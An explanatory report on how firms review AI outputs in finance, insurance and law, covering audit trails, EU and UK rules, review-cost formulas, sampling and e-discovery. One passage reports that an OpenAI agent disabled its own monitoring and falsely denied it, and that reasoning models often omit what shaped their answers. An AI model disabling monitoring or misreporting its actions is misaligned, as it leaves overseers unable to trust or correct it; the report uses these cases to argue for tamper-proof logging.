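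We can't tell from the short review times how many denials were wrong, because a well-written rule could produce mostly correct denials with no doctor at all. Appeals don't show the number either. ProPublica reported that when Cigna considered adding one test to the system, it expected only about 5% of patients to appeal. Those who appeal probably also have stronger cases than those who don't.

Patients sued in July 2023. In March 2025, in *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, a federal judge in California dismissed some of their claims and let others go ahead. At that stage, a judge decides whether the alleged conduct would be illegal if it happened, so the ruling doesn't establish that doctors spent 1.2 seconds on each case or that any particular share of the denials was wrong.

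### What firms said in 2026

Surveys may reveal errors that firms don't publish. Three from 2026 received a lot of attention, but each had a headline that was broader than the question respondents were asked.

Workiva, which sells financial reporting software, asked executives in finance, audit and sustainability how confident they would be that AI outputs in an annual report were accurate without human review. About 84% were very or somewhat confident, but 26% of the same executives said internal audits had found AI errors that reached the board or people outside the company (Accounting Today's *84% of execs trust AI is accurate* (2026)). A company counts the same in the 26% whether its auditors found one error or a thousand, so the figure isn't an error rate. A company that never audits its AI outputs would truthfully answer that its audits have found nothing, so a low figure might reflect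 a lack of auditing rather than accurate AI.

Macabacus, which makes software for building and checking financial models, surveyed its users and announced in September that 62% of financial professionals said an AI error had reached a client (Macabacus' *62% of financial services professionals say an AI-generated error* (2026)). *Most finance firms have sent clients an AI-generated error* (Randall, 2026) reports that this 62% believed an error had reached a client or an internal decision-maker in the past year. Of these respondents, 46% chose the answer that this had probably happened but no one had noticed. That answer is a guess, but an informed one, because these people know how carefully they check.

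Among analysts and associates, who often produce the drafts, 43% said AI had made them more confident in their models and presentations, compared with 29% of the vice presidents and directors who review them. Randall sees a danger in the juniors' confidence, but greater confidence among the reviewers would be worse. Most respondents (85%) spent at least half an hour checking AI-made material before it went to a client, but the share of errors they caught is unknown.

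In April, Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance software and services, asked 230 American banking professionals which area of AI incident response their institution was least prepared for. In this third survey, the *AI Risk and Governance Index* (2026), 38% chose reporting AI failures to regulators and 34% chose "model kill-switch protocols", the procedures for shutting a model down.

American Banker added the two figures together under the headline *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* (Crosman, 2026). The survey doesn't support this, because respondents had to name a weakest area even if their bank was very well prepared, and several might work at the same bank. It is still worrying that a third of these professionals thought shutting down a model was their bank's weakest point. A bank could test whether it can shut down a model by switching one off when business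 is quiet and timing how long it takes. Grant Thornton (2026), an accounting firm that surveyed 950 executives, found that banks were more likely than any other industry to call their AI controls untested.

### Why speed is easier to measure than errors

Software records when someone opens and finishes each item, so a firm can measure how fast the work goes at almost no cost. The figures for Choi and Xie's monthly close, HSBC's alerts and Upstart's automated loans all come from such records, and there is little reason to doubt that these systems save a lot of time.

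To count the errors that got past its checks, a firm has to pay people to redo finished work, and any errors they find make the firm look worse. Medicare and mortgage lenders do this because the law or a powerful buyer requires it. U.S. Bank had no such requirement and stopped. Public filings don't supply the missing information. HCLTech's *Measuring AI Incidents and Impacts in the US Financial Sector* reports that companies mention AI risk more often than they used to, but in general terms that leave out actual incidents.

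## What must an audit trail record, and what do the rules require?

Software that times reviewers already keeps part of an audit trail, a record that lets an outsider reconstruct what the AI produced, who checked it, how, and with what result. The outsider may be an auditor, a regulator, a court, or a new manager who wants to know why a supplier's bills went to the wrong account. By then, the people involved may have forgotten the case or left the firm.

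### One invoice

Suppose a supplier bills a firm 6,200 dollars for an air-conditioning unit. The AI codes the bill as a repair, which would count as a cost in the current year. A bookkeeper changes the code to equipment, a cost the firm spreads over the years it expects to use the unit. A full record might look like this:

| What to record | Entry for this invoice |
|---|---|
| Input | The invoice as it arrived on March 3 at 9:12, with a hash |
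| Model | Supplier, exact version and settings |
| Instructions | Full text of the prompt, version 12 |
| Sources retrieved | The firm's list of accounts; its equipment policy of January 2024 |
| Output | "Repairs", confidence 0.93 |
| Automated checks | Total recomputed: correct. Supplier's bank details looked up: match. Purchase order looked up: match |
| Reviewer | Name and job title; opened the invoice at 10:41:05 and the current equipment policy at 10:41:50 |
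| Change and reason | "Repairs" to "Equipment" at 10:43:20, because the limit is now 5,000 dollars |
| Result | Entry posted at 10:43:21 under "Equipment" |

An outsider can tell from this record why the AI went wrong. It used the 2024 policy, which in this example counted only purchases above 10,000 dollars as equipment. The firm can now search for every other invoice between 5,000 and 10,000 dollars that the AI coded from the old policy. Without the row on sources, the error would look like a one-off misjudgment, and the firm would probably correct only that invoice.

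The AI's original output is easy to lose. If the software keeps only the final code, the bookkeeper's correction erases the record of the error, and the firm can't calculate its override rate. Running the invoice through the AI again won't reliably recover the output, because the model may answer differently the second time or its supplier may have withdrawn that version.

The entries for automated checks need to name what each check tested. A reader who saw only "Validation passed" would think the account code had been checked, when these three checks covered only the total, the bank details and the purchase order.

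The hash in the first row is a short code that software calculates from the file. If anyone alters the invoice, recalculating the hash gives a different code. A firm can protect the log in a similar way by including each entry's hash in the next entry, so that a changed entry no longer matches the hash stored after it. Someone able to rewrite the whole log could recalculate all the hashes, so the firm should also keep a copy of the latest one where that person can't reach it.

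Regulators have started to ask for parts of this. In June 2026, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which sets global standards for financial regulation, published draft guidance that recommended tracking changes to the prompts and settings of generative AI. It also recommended that firms keep an inventory of their AI uses, listing the purpose, limitations, data sources and accountable people for each. An inventory describes the system, so a bank with an excellent inventory might still be unable to explain a particular decision.

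### Proof of approval and evidence of checking

A name and a time next to "approved" prove only that somebody using that person's account clicked a button. The air-conditioning record is better evidence of review, because the bookkeeper gave a reason that depends on having read the current policy. But most outputs are right, and accepting a correct code leaves the same record whether or not the reviewer checked it. For these items, firms have to rely on indirect measures.

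Review times are most useful for identifying decisions made too quickly for the reviewer to have read the file. If a claim file takes at least two minutes to read, a decision after five seconds is too quick, as with Cigna's average of 1.2 seconds per denial. A firm should look at individual times because an average can hide very short reviews. For example, if a hundred files average 60 seconds each, 50 could have taken two seconds and the other 50 could have taken 118.

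A long review time is weak evidence of attention, because the reviewer may have been on the phone. Even attentive reviewers can miss errors. In Beck and colleagues' study, people checking emissions tables spent as long on the ones they misjudged as on the rest. If a firm sets a minimum review time, reviewers may also simply leave files open for longer.

A log of the sources a reviewer opened is stronger evidence of checking. If a consulting report cites 45 sources and the reviewer opened none, they didn't check them, unless they used a printout or another computer. If they opened all 45, they could have noticed a false claim, but the log can't show whether they read the right page or understood it. A firm could ask reviewers to note the page that supports each important claim. These notes take time to write, but they are harder to fake, and a second person can check each one in seconds.

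The override rate is ambiguous by itself, but it becomes more useful when the firm has some idea of the AI's error rate. Suppose the AI gets 2% of invoices wrong and a reviewer finds 80% of the errors. Ignoring false alarms, the chance that this reviewer changes nothing in 500 invoices is $(1-0.016)^{500}$, or about 1 in 3,000, so a reviewer who changes nothing almost certainly isn't finding 80% of the errors. If the AI's error rate is 0.1%, a reviewer who finds 80% of the errors has a 67% chance of changing nothing.

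Comparing reviewers also helps, provided the software assigns work at random. Suppose two reviewers each get 5,000 invoices from the same queue, and one changes 80 while the other changes 8. Both probably received about the same number of errors, so either the second is missing most of them or the first is changing correct codes. Checking the first reviewer's 80 changes can show which, and takes far less time than rechecking all 10,000 invoices.

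None of these measures replaces seeded errors, but they are worth collecting because they can show cheaply that no real review took place.

### Why the AI's explanation is not a record

Many AI systems will explain their answers when asked. If someone asks in September why the system coded the air-conditioning unit as a repair in March, it will probably give a sensible explanation about maintenance costs. That explanation is a guess unless the system has the log, and even then it is an interpretation of records that the auditor could read directly.

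Explanations written at the time are better, but they can also omit the actual cause of an answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time. Both are now old models.

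An AI system's account of its actions can also be false. ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026) that an OpenAI agent falsely denied weakening its monitoring. A firm therefore needs the software around the AI to log which files the AI opened and which commands it ran, and the AI must not be able to edit that log. If the AI writes "I compared the invoice with the purchase order" but the log shows no access to the purchase order, the auditor should believe the log.

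The FSB's draft recommended logging the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering), where appropriate, to help explain outputs. This can be useful because the reasoning may mention an outdated policy that nobody had thought to look for. But the reasoning should be recorded as part of the output, and an auditor should treat it as a lead to follow up.

### Logs and oversight under the EU AI Act

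The European Union's AI Act applies its main duties to "high-risk" systems, including AI that assesses people's creditworthiness, sets life or health insurance prices, decides who gets public benefits or screens job applicants. *Article 12 and the Logging Mandate* (2026), by the AI security vendor FireTail, says the logging duty applies to most enterprises that use AI in their operations. That seems too broad, because the Act's list doesn't include coding invoices or drafting consulting reports.

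Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk systems to build in automatic logging of events over the system's lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and monitor how the system works. As the appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* notes, the Act gives no specific guidance on what data to record, so a supplier could satisfy Article 12 without logging everything in the invoice table.

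Among high-risk systems, Article 12 of the AI Act explicitly requires logs to identify the human reviewer only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. According to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), those logs must record when someone used the system, the reference database, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though governments can waive this rule for police and border control.

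According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, suppliers must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26 sets the same minimum for firms that use the systems. Six months is short for many disputes. If a bank keeps its logs for only six months and refuses a loan in January, it will have deleted the evidence by the time the applicant complains in September.

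Article 14, on human oversight, requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. Suppliers must also enable those people to remain aware of automation bias. Awareness may not help much, because warnings worked inconsistently in Vicente and Matute's experiments. Article 26 requires firms that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it.

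Article 15 requires suppliers to declare how accurate a high-risk system is, but not how many of the system's errors an overseer catches. A bank could therefore know the measured accuracy of its credit model but have no figure for how many of the model's errors its staff catch, even though the number of errors that get through depends on both.

These high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on July 27 postponed them (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they now start on December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those for recruitment and credit, and on August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

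### Meaningful involvement in data protection law

Data protection law already covers some of the same decisions. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply for contracts, legal authorisation and explicit consent. An employer can't avoid the rule by having someone approve the results without properly considering them. European data protection authorities' 2018 guidelines required oversight by someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data.

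The EU's highest court went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA calculated credit scores and left the loan decisions to lenders. The court held that the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. So if a low score nearly always leads to a refusal in practice, a bank employee's signature doesn't necessarily make that refusal a human decision.

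Britain has relaxed its version of the rule. Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that on February 5, 2026, new provisions replaced a general ban, which had narrow exceptions, with a more permissive system based on safeguards. Firms must tell people about such decisions and let them comment, contest the result and ask for human intervention. Decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records, remain more restricted. A British insurer that wants to decide medical claims automatically therefore needs either the customer's explicit consent or another specific legal ground.

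The British test is whether a decision has "no meaningful human involvement". In March, the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, proposed how to apply the test in its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). Under the draft, the reviewer should be trained to understand the system, consider the data behind the decision, and have the authority to change it. The review has to come before the decision takes effect. Designing the system or typing in the data doesn't count as involvement.

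These criteria apply to every decision about a person, so the ICO doesn't accept ad hoc spot-checks. This affects firms that send only doubtful cases to staff. If a lender's software decides 900 applications by itself and passes 100 to an employee, the 900 decisions are solely automated, however carefully the employee reviews the rest. The lender may still be allowed to work this way, but it must give the 900 applicants the safeguards.

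The ICO also expects firms to record how the human was involved. In older guidance, it expected them to record every decision an AI system makes, whether the person affected asked for human intervention or contested the decision, and whether the decision changed as a result. Such a record would help a firm find wrongful refusals, but mostly those where the applicant complained.

A reviewer who nearly always agrees with the AI can create a legal problem. In 2019 the ICO warned that if reviewers routinely agree with a system and can't demonstrate that they genuinely assessed its outputs, their decisions may count as solely automated (Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019)). A careful reviewer of a very accurate system will also agree nearly every time, so only evidence of checking distinguishes that reviewer from one who approves outputs without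 assessing them.

Firms find this evidence hard to produce. At an ICO roundtable on recruitment, described in *Meaningful human involvement*, a key challenge raised was ensuring and demonstrating that human involvement was more than a token. The criteria also leave out how often the reviewer is right, so a trained, attentive employee with full authority could satisfy all of them and still miss half the errors.

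The EU and British rules both protect people who are the subject of a decision. They therefore apply to a refused loan or a denied insurance claim, but not to the air-conditioning invoice or to consulting reports in general.

### American banks

For 15 years, American banks followed supervisory guidance known as SR 11-7 when they tested and controlled their models. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other regulators replaced it with SR 26-2, which excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving" (Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026)). The new guidance also excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules that involve no statistical, economic or financial theory.

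Suppose a bank uses a language model to summarise money-laundering alerts, a rule to check that the totals in each summary add up, and an older statistical model to rank the alerts. SR 26-2 covers only the statistical model. The bank is supposed to use its own risk management practices to choose suitable controls for the other two. Even for the statistical model, the guidance isn't enforceable, although regulators can still act against violations of law or unsafe practices. Regulators expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

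Some of its principles would suit expert review. One is "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by people with enough expertise, independence and standing in the organisation to get things changed. A junior bookkeeper who spots an error but can't persuade anyone to fix it lacks that standing. The guidance also recommends comparing a model's outputs with real outcomes, and notes that this helps to evaluate expert judgment when the model's design relies heavily on it. A bank could evaluate its reviewers in the same way, by comparing their decisions with what later turned out to be right.

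The section on documentation is one short paragraph and doesn't list what a record should contain. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece in American Banker, argues that examiners will still ask banks how they test and challenge generative AI. It accepts that the old guidance fitted language models badly, but objects to removing it without a replacement. The OCC, one of the three agencies, says in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that the regulators plan to ask banks for information about how they use AI, including generative and agentic AI.

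### Auditors

Auditing has the clearest rule about what an outsider must be able to reconstruct. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of companies listed in the United States. Its documentation standard, AS 1215, requires enough detail for an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the audit to understand the work, the evidence and the conclusions. The file must also show who did each piece of work, who reviewed it and when. Firms keep these files for seven years.

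The standard makes no exception for AI. If an AI system tests a sample of invoices for the auditor, the file must explain the test well enough for the stranger to follow it, which probably means keeping the prompt, the sources and the original output. A reviewer's name and a date prove only that the reviewer approved the work, which may still contain errors. In experiments, audit reviewers missed about half of the planted errors.

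In July 2024, PCAOB staff reported on conversations with audit firms about generative AI. The firms generally held the staff who used it responsible for the results and expected senior colleagues to supervise the work as closely as they would without AI. The same supervision may not be enough if AI makes different mistakes from junior staff or produces more work for each senior to read.

In June 2025, Britain's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), published guidance on using and documenting AI in audits, along with a review of how the six largest firms approve automated tools, including AI. The FRC found that the firms had processes for certifying a tool before use but generally didn't formally monitor how the tools affected audit quality. The firms could therefore show an inspector that they had approved a tool, but had little evidence about whether audits got better or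 worse afterwards.

### Lawyers

Lawyers owe duties to the court that no AI policy can delegate. Under Rule 11 of the American federal rules of civil procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments have a proper basis. In *Park v. Kim* (2024), where a lawyer had cited a case invented by ChatGPT, a federal appeals court held that lawyers must at the very least read the authorities they rely on and so confirm that they exist. Unlike most rules about review, this one specifies the check the lawyer must carry out.

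English judges took a similar position in June 2025, when they heard *Ayinde v Haringey* together with a case in which a solicitor had relied on his client's research and filed 45 citations, 18 of them to cases that don't exist. The court held that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources before using them in their work. It also warned that guidance alone was not enough and that the leaders of the profession had to make sure lawyers followed it.

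Outside court, the amount of checking required depends on the tool and the task, under Formal Opinion 512, which the American Bar Association issued in July 2024. A lawyer who uses AI to summarise a large set of contracts may not need to read them all if they have already compared the tool's summaries of a smaller set with the contracts themselves and found the summaries accurate. Under the opinion, lawyers should check AI output, including citations, before submitting it to a court.

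These duties don't generally require a log of the checks. A law firm might still want one, since a lawyer accused of filing without reading the cited decisions could use it to show when they opened each one.

### Should a person approve every item?

Some regulators doubt that approving each item can remain the main safeguard. In the speech *Agents of change*, Bank of England deputy governor Breeden (2026) called relying on a human in the loop for all agent actions "unlikely to be realistic". Breeden was discussing agents that trade in markets and make payments for customers, and suggested that they may need more sophisticated governance and accountability.

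Suppose an agent takes five actions on each of 10,000 invoices, such as opening the file, finding the supplier and scheduling the payment. At a minute each, approving every action would take about 833 hours, while reviewing only the finished entries would take about 167 hours. Most of the approvals would be for harmless steps, so reviewers would get used to approving without looking.

Other objections concern quality. In the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), which record a discussion among people from industry and academia, one member thought that errors may become hard to detect as firms use more AI. The member also thought that firms may have to monitor the parts of a system in real time rather than its outputs. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, from the trade publication Risk.net, reports that Bank of England and FSB executives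 consider human oversight of individual outputs inadequate for managing generative AI, and want firms to make someone responsible for the integrity of the whole process.

This fits the evidence that reviewers miss many errors. Someone responsible for the whole process, unlike someone who answers only for individual approvals, has a reason to ask whether the AI misreads every foreign invoice or whether the queue is too long for anyone to review properly.

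The case for individual approval is strongest when a mistake would seriously harm one person or can't be undone. A low overall error rate doesn't help someone whose cancer treatment an insurer wrongly refused. Since January 2025, California has barred AI from denying care as medically unnecessary and required a licensed doctor or other qualified health professional to make that decision. A reviewer who opens the files and catches only half of the wrongful denials still spares those patients an appeal.

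In its final guidance, published in October, the FSB said firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when agents must seek human approval and should oversee higher-risk uses more intensively, according to Reuters' *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026). The FSB also dropped an earlier recommendation to treat AI as "synthetic employees", because agents may interpret their goals in unexpected ways.

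For the invoices, a firm might require approval for any payment above 10,000 dollars or to a new bank account. If that covers 3% of the invoices, a person can spend half an hour on each of the 300 approvals in less time than it would take to review all 10,000 entries for a minute each. The payment system should block these payments until a person approves them, since an agent that has to ask for permission might fail to ask. A trigger based on size still doesn't catch small, repeated errors, such as a supplier's monthly bill that always goes to the wrong account.

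Responsibility for the whole process can also become a formality. An executive who signs a yearly statement that the firm's AI controls are effective, without an estimate of how many errors they miss, is much like a doctor who signs denials without opening the files.

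## What evidence would justify reducing or removing human review?

Human review takes time on every item but helps only when the item is wrong. As the AI improves, review eventually costs more than the errors it prevents. A firm that wants to stop reviewing has to know at what point this happens and show that its AI has passed it.

### When checking stops paying

*Counting the Bandages* gives a formula for this point. Suppose the AI gets a share $q$ of items wrong, and a reviewer looking at a wrong item takes $\kappa$ minutes on average to find the error. Repairing it takes $R$ minutes, while an error that escapes costs someone $c$ minutes later on. In the first minute of checking, the chance of finding an error is about $q/\kappa$, because the item has to be wrong and the reviewer has to come across the error in that minute. Finding it saves $c-R$ minutes. So the first minute is worth spending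 only if

$$\frac{q}{\kappa}(c-R)>1, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad q>\frac{\kappa}{c-R}$$

If checking an output takes 5 minutes, repairing an error takes 10 and sorting out a missed error takes 600, checking saves time when the AI is wrong in more than $5/590$, or 0.85%, of outputs.

Solomon Lijo, an independent researcher, prepared the paper with a lot of help from Anthropic's Claude. Readers can check the formula themselves, though, because the argument above is most of the proof. The mathematics comes from work on search that Bernard Koopman did for the US Navy in the 1940s.

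The threshold depends heavily on what an escaped error costs. The reviewer in the invoice example finds 80% of errors in one minute, which corresponds to a $\kappa$ of about 0.62 minutes, and spends five minutes on each flag. At 40 dollars an hour, a 25-dollar error costs 37.5 minutes, so the threshold is about 1.9%, close to the AI's error rate of 2%. A 5,000-dollar error costs 7,500 minutes and lowers the threshold to about one invoice in 12,000. (Both figures ignore false alarms, which make checking more expensive and so raise the threshold.)

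When the AI's error rate $q$ is above the threshold, the best review time per item is $\kappa$ times the natural logarithm of $q$ divided by the threshold. With a 0.85% threshold, that is about 12 minutes if the AI is wrong 10% of the time and less than one minute if it is wrong 1% of the time. In both cases, 0.85% of items still contain an error after review, because a reviewer who knows the AI has improved checks less. Better AI therefore makes the work faster, but the results don't get more accurate until the AI's own error rate falls below the threshold.

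A reviewer who misjudges the AI's error rate wastes time, and trusting the AI too much wastes more than trusting it too little. In the same example, a reviewer who thinks a very unreliable AI is ten times better than it is loses 33.5 minutes per item, including time lost later to the errors, while one who thinks it is ten times worse than it is loses 7 minutes.

### What the formula leaves out

Lijo assumes that each item contains at most one error that matters, that a reviewer is equally likely to find it in every minute of looking, and that repairs always work. Lijo also assumes that the reviewer knows the AI's error rate, chooses the checking time that minimises total minutes, doesn't stop early after finding an error, and never raises a false alarm.

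The threshold depends most on the assumption of steady searching. If the reviewer first spends three minutes opening the file and working out what it is about, with no chance of finding an error, checking has to justify that time too, and the threshold in the first example rises from 0.85% to about 2.1%. When Lijo tried two other patterns of searching, the logarithmic rule failed and the share of escaped errors varied.

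The results change less if the reviewer can stop at the first error. The share of escaped errors is then 0.84% when the AI is wrong 2% of the time and 0.60% when it is wrong 30% of the time. Whatever the search pattern, a reviewer who trusts the AI too much checks no more than one who knows the true error rate, and lets through at least as many errors.

A firm therefore shouldn't adopt 0.85% as a standard. It can estimate $\kappa$ by timing how long its reviewers take to find seeded errors, and $c$ from what it cost to resolve past errors. Estimating $c$ is harder, since a firm knows only about the errors that somebody eventually noticed.

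### How many clean items it takes

To show that the error rate is below the threshold, the firm needs to have experts audit a random sample, working out the right answers without seeing the AI's. If the true error rate is $q$, the chance that $n$ audited items are all correct is $(1-q)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $q$ gives about $3/n$, the highest error rate still reasonably compatible with finding no errors in the sample. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

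By this rule, a firm needs 352 clean items to rule out an error rate above 0.85% with 95% confidence. But auditors miss errors too, and if they find only 80%, the firm has to divide its bound by 0.8, so 352 clean items rule out only rates above about 1.06%. The table gives the approximate number of clean items needed.

| Error rate to rule out | Auditors find every error | Auditors find 80% | Auditors find 50% |
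|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85% | 352 | 440 | 700 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 3,750 | 6,000 |

The correction works only if the auditors catch each kind of error at least some of the time. If they never notice missing liabilities, for example, no sample is large enough to show that the AI doesn't omit them.

The time this takes depends on the work. If coding an invoice from scratch takes three minutes, 352 invoices take less than 18 hours. *Counting the Bandages* assumes that writing one of its financial briefs by hand takes 90 minutes, so 352 briefs would take 528 hours, or about 13 working weeks. A firm that produces ten such briefs a month will probably never have enough evidence to justify ending review.

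A good system can also fail the test. An AI with a true error rate of 0.4%, less than half the threshold, has only a 24% chance of getting all 352 items right. The firm could instead plan a larger sample and allow a few errors. About 560 items with at most one error, or 740 with at most two, would support the same conclusion. The firm has to set the sample size and error limit in advance, because an AI that is wrong 0.85% of the time has a 5% chance of passing one 352-item test but a 23% chance of passing at least once in five tries.

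Checking similar outputs gives less evidence about the error rate than checking the same number of unrelated ones. In Lijo's experiments with AI drafts, a small model made no errors in 140 briefs. If the briefs had been unrelated, this would rule out an error rate above 2.1%, well below that task's break-even point of 4.5%. But they came from only 20 sets of company filings, so the evidence is weaker than that.

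A sample can also contain few of the items that matter. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on AI-written code, used Claude Opus 5.5 to decide which papers were relevant. An engineer then judged a random sample of 322 papers without seeing the AI's decisions, and agreed with the AI on 91.4% of the papers. The AI had excluded two of the 53 papers that the engineer considered relevant. That is a miss rate of 3.8%, but with only 53 relevant papers, the true rate could be from about 0.5% to 13%.

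### What undoes the guarantee

The firm's sample tests one version of a model, with one set of instructions, on one mix of work. If the supplier updates the model, the old sample no longer applies, even if the new version is better on average. Panda's results for Claude Sonnet 4 and its successor showed how much can change between versions.

A change in the work has the same effect. Suppose the AI gets 20% of foreign invoices wrong, but these make up only 1% of the total. A sample of 352 invoices would contain three or four foreign ones, and could easily include no errors. If the firm then opens an office abroad and foreign invoices rise to 10% of the total, errors on those invoices alone bring the overall error rate to at least 2%, even though the AI hasn't changed.

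A clean sample also puts an upper limit on the likely error rate, but not on the cost of a single error. Suppose the AI approves a fraudulent payment of 2 million dollars on one invoice in 10,000. A sample of 352 invoices has about a 3% chance of including such an invoice, and even a sample of 3,000 has only a 26% chance. This error costs an average of 200 dollars per invoice. Ordinary errors at the 0.85% threshold cost an average of 3.40 dollars per invoice if each takes ten hours to sort out at 40 dollars an hour. A firm can't rule out disasters this rare by sampling, so it needs separate protection, such as mandatory approval of large payments.

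### How lawyers stopped reading everything

Lawyers have already reduced human review of documents in American lawsuits, and the courts have accepted it. Each side has to hand over the documents relevant to the other's requests, and a large company may have millions of emails to search. Traditionally, people read every document and marked it as relevant or not. Software can instead learn from lawyers' decisions on some of the documents and sort the rest.

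*Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient* (Grossman and Cormack, 2011) presents evidence against many lawyers' belief that reading everything was the safest method. In one study, two teams of professional reviewers separately read the same 5,000 documents from a merger investigation. Of the documents that at least one team marked as relevant, only 28% were marked by both. In an older experiment by Blair and Maron, paralegals using keyword searches found 20% of the relevant documents but believed they had found 75%.

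Grossman and Cormack then compared the two methods using a 2009 exercise run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The exercise used 836,165 emails and attachments from Enron, the failed energy company. Two teams, one of them Cormack's own at the University of Waterloo, answered five mock requests for documents with software and some reading. Law students and professional reviewers judged samples of the same documents by hand, and a senior lawyer settled disputes.

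| Average over five requests | Relevant documents found | Selected documents that were relevant |
|---|---|---|
| Software and some reading | 76.7% | 84.7% |
| Reading everything (estimated from samples) | 59.3% | 31.7% |

The difference in the first column was not statistically significant and varied widely between requests. On one request the manual reviewers would have found 25% of the relevant documents and the software-assisted team found 87%, while on another the manual reviewers did slightly better. The difference in the second column was very clear. The software-assisted teams read only 1.9% of the documents on average.

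Grossman and Cormack examined 211 of the manual reviewers' misses and judged that 65% were errors under any reasonable reading of the request. For example, one reviewer looking for emails about destroying documents rejected a message in which an employee planned to be shredding until 11am.

The comparison has weaknesses. Grossman and Cormack chose two of the eleven teams already knowing that those two had done best, though the clear differences remained after a correction for this. The senior lawyer considered only the judgments that a team appealed. At Waterloo, people had read every document the team selected. So the results support reading far fewer documents, but they don't show what happens when nobody reads any.

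In 2012, Judge Andrew Peck, who had commented on a draft of Grossman and Cormack's article, approved software-assisted review in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe*. In 2015, he wrote in another case that it was "black letter law" that courts would permit such review, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, by Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues.

### Sampling the discarded documents

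To test the result, the plan approved in *Da Silva Moore* included reading a random sample of 2,399 documents that the software had discarded. The "elusion rate" is lawyers' term for the share of discarded documents that are relevant. It corresponds to the share of wrong invoices among those that passed a check.

Courts haven't agreed on how good the result must be. Ahmadia and colleagues cite a 2024 order in a case against Uber that required the company to disclose what share of the relevant documents it had found, but set no minimum. According to the law firm Sidley, the parties in *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, also from 2024, disputed which rate to measure and how precisely. One side wanted 98% confidence with a margin of error of two percentage points, which would take a sample of up to about 3,400 documents. The other wanted 95% confidence with a margin of five points, which would take up to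 about 385.

A poor review can still have a low elusion rate. If only 1% of the documents are relevant, a firm that discards every document unread will have an elusion rate of 1%. To judge the review, someone also has to estimate the share of relevant documents it found. Lawyers call this share "recall", and it is the same as the detection rate.

In a 2026 study, the American law firm Redgrave ran two reviews of 45,004 documents from an archive on the opioid industry. In one, 24 people worked with older software for 1,123 hours. In the other, a lawyer spent 18 hours instructing a generative AI tool, Relativity aiR. An expert then judged a random sample of 1,000 documents without seeing either result. Keeling, a co-author of the study, reports in *Results Are In*, published on the tool supplier's website, that the AI found 88% of the relevant documents and the team found 64%.

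The team had put its figure at 100% after checking a sample of the documents it had set aside. Cameron, in *Gen AI TAR*, explains that this check couldn't reveal documents that reviewers had read and wrongly marked as irrelevant. The software had also been trained on those mistakes. A firm will overestimate its performance in the same way if it samples only the items its software passed and assumes its reviewers handled the rest correctly.

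The comparison between the two methods was less fair than it looks. Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, point out that the junior lawyers made the final decisions in one review and the AI made them in the other.

| Who makes the final decision | Older software: relevant documents found | AI: relevant documents found |
|---|---|---|
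| Junior lawyers | 64% | 59.5% |
| The software or AI | 97% | 88% |

So the AI did not outperform the older software under either rule. Cormack and Grossman helped develop a rival method, which also does well in their analysis, but their argument does not depend on that method.

The older software gave the lawyers 34,409 of the 45,004 documents, including 97% of the relevant ones. That was most of the collection, so accepting all of it would have been of little use. The table also shows that the lawyers removed tens of thousands of irrelevant documents but rejected about a thousand relevant ones, about a third of the relevant documents they received. Whether that was worthwhile depends on which mistake matters more, as it does with claims and invoices.

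### Generative AI in court

*Guardrails Before Greenlights*, published by the law firm Winston & Strawn in January 2026, reported that no court had declared generative AI reasonable for deciding relevance. Six months later, in *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, a federal court in California let LinkedIn rely on Relativity aiR for final decisions. *Court greenlights generative AI for document review* (Peck, 2026) calls this the first federal ruling of its kind, though the plaintiffs had not objected to the AI itself. ComplexDiscovery's *Federal Magistrate Judge Treats LinkedIn's Relativity aiR Workflow as TAR* notes that the order sets no precedent.

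LinkedIn said people had checked samples from each category of the AI's decisions. The plaintiffs asked for the results, including an estimate of the elusion rate, which is the share of documents marked not relevant that are actually relevant. The court denied the request because the plaintiffs had not identified a specific problem with the documents they received. LinkedIn could therefore use the AI's decisions without telling the plaintiffs how many relevant documents the AI had missed.

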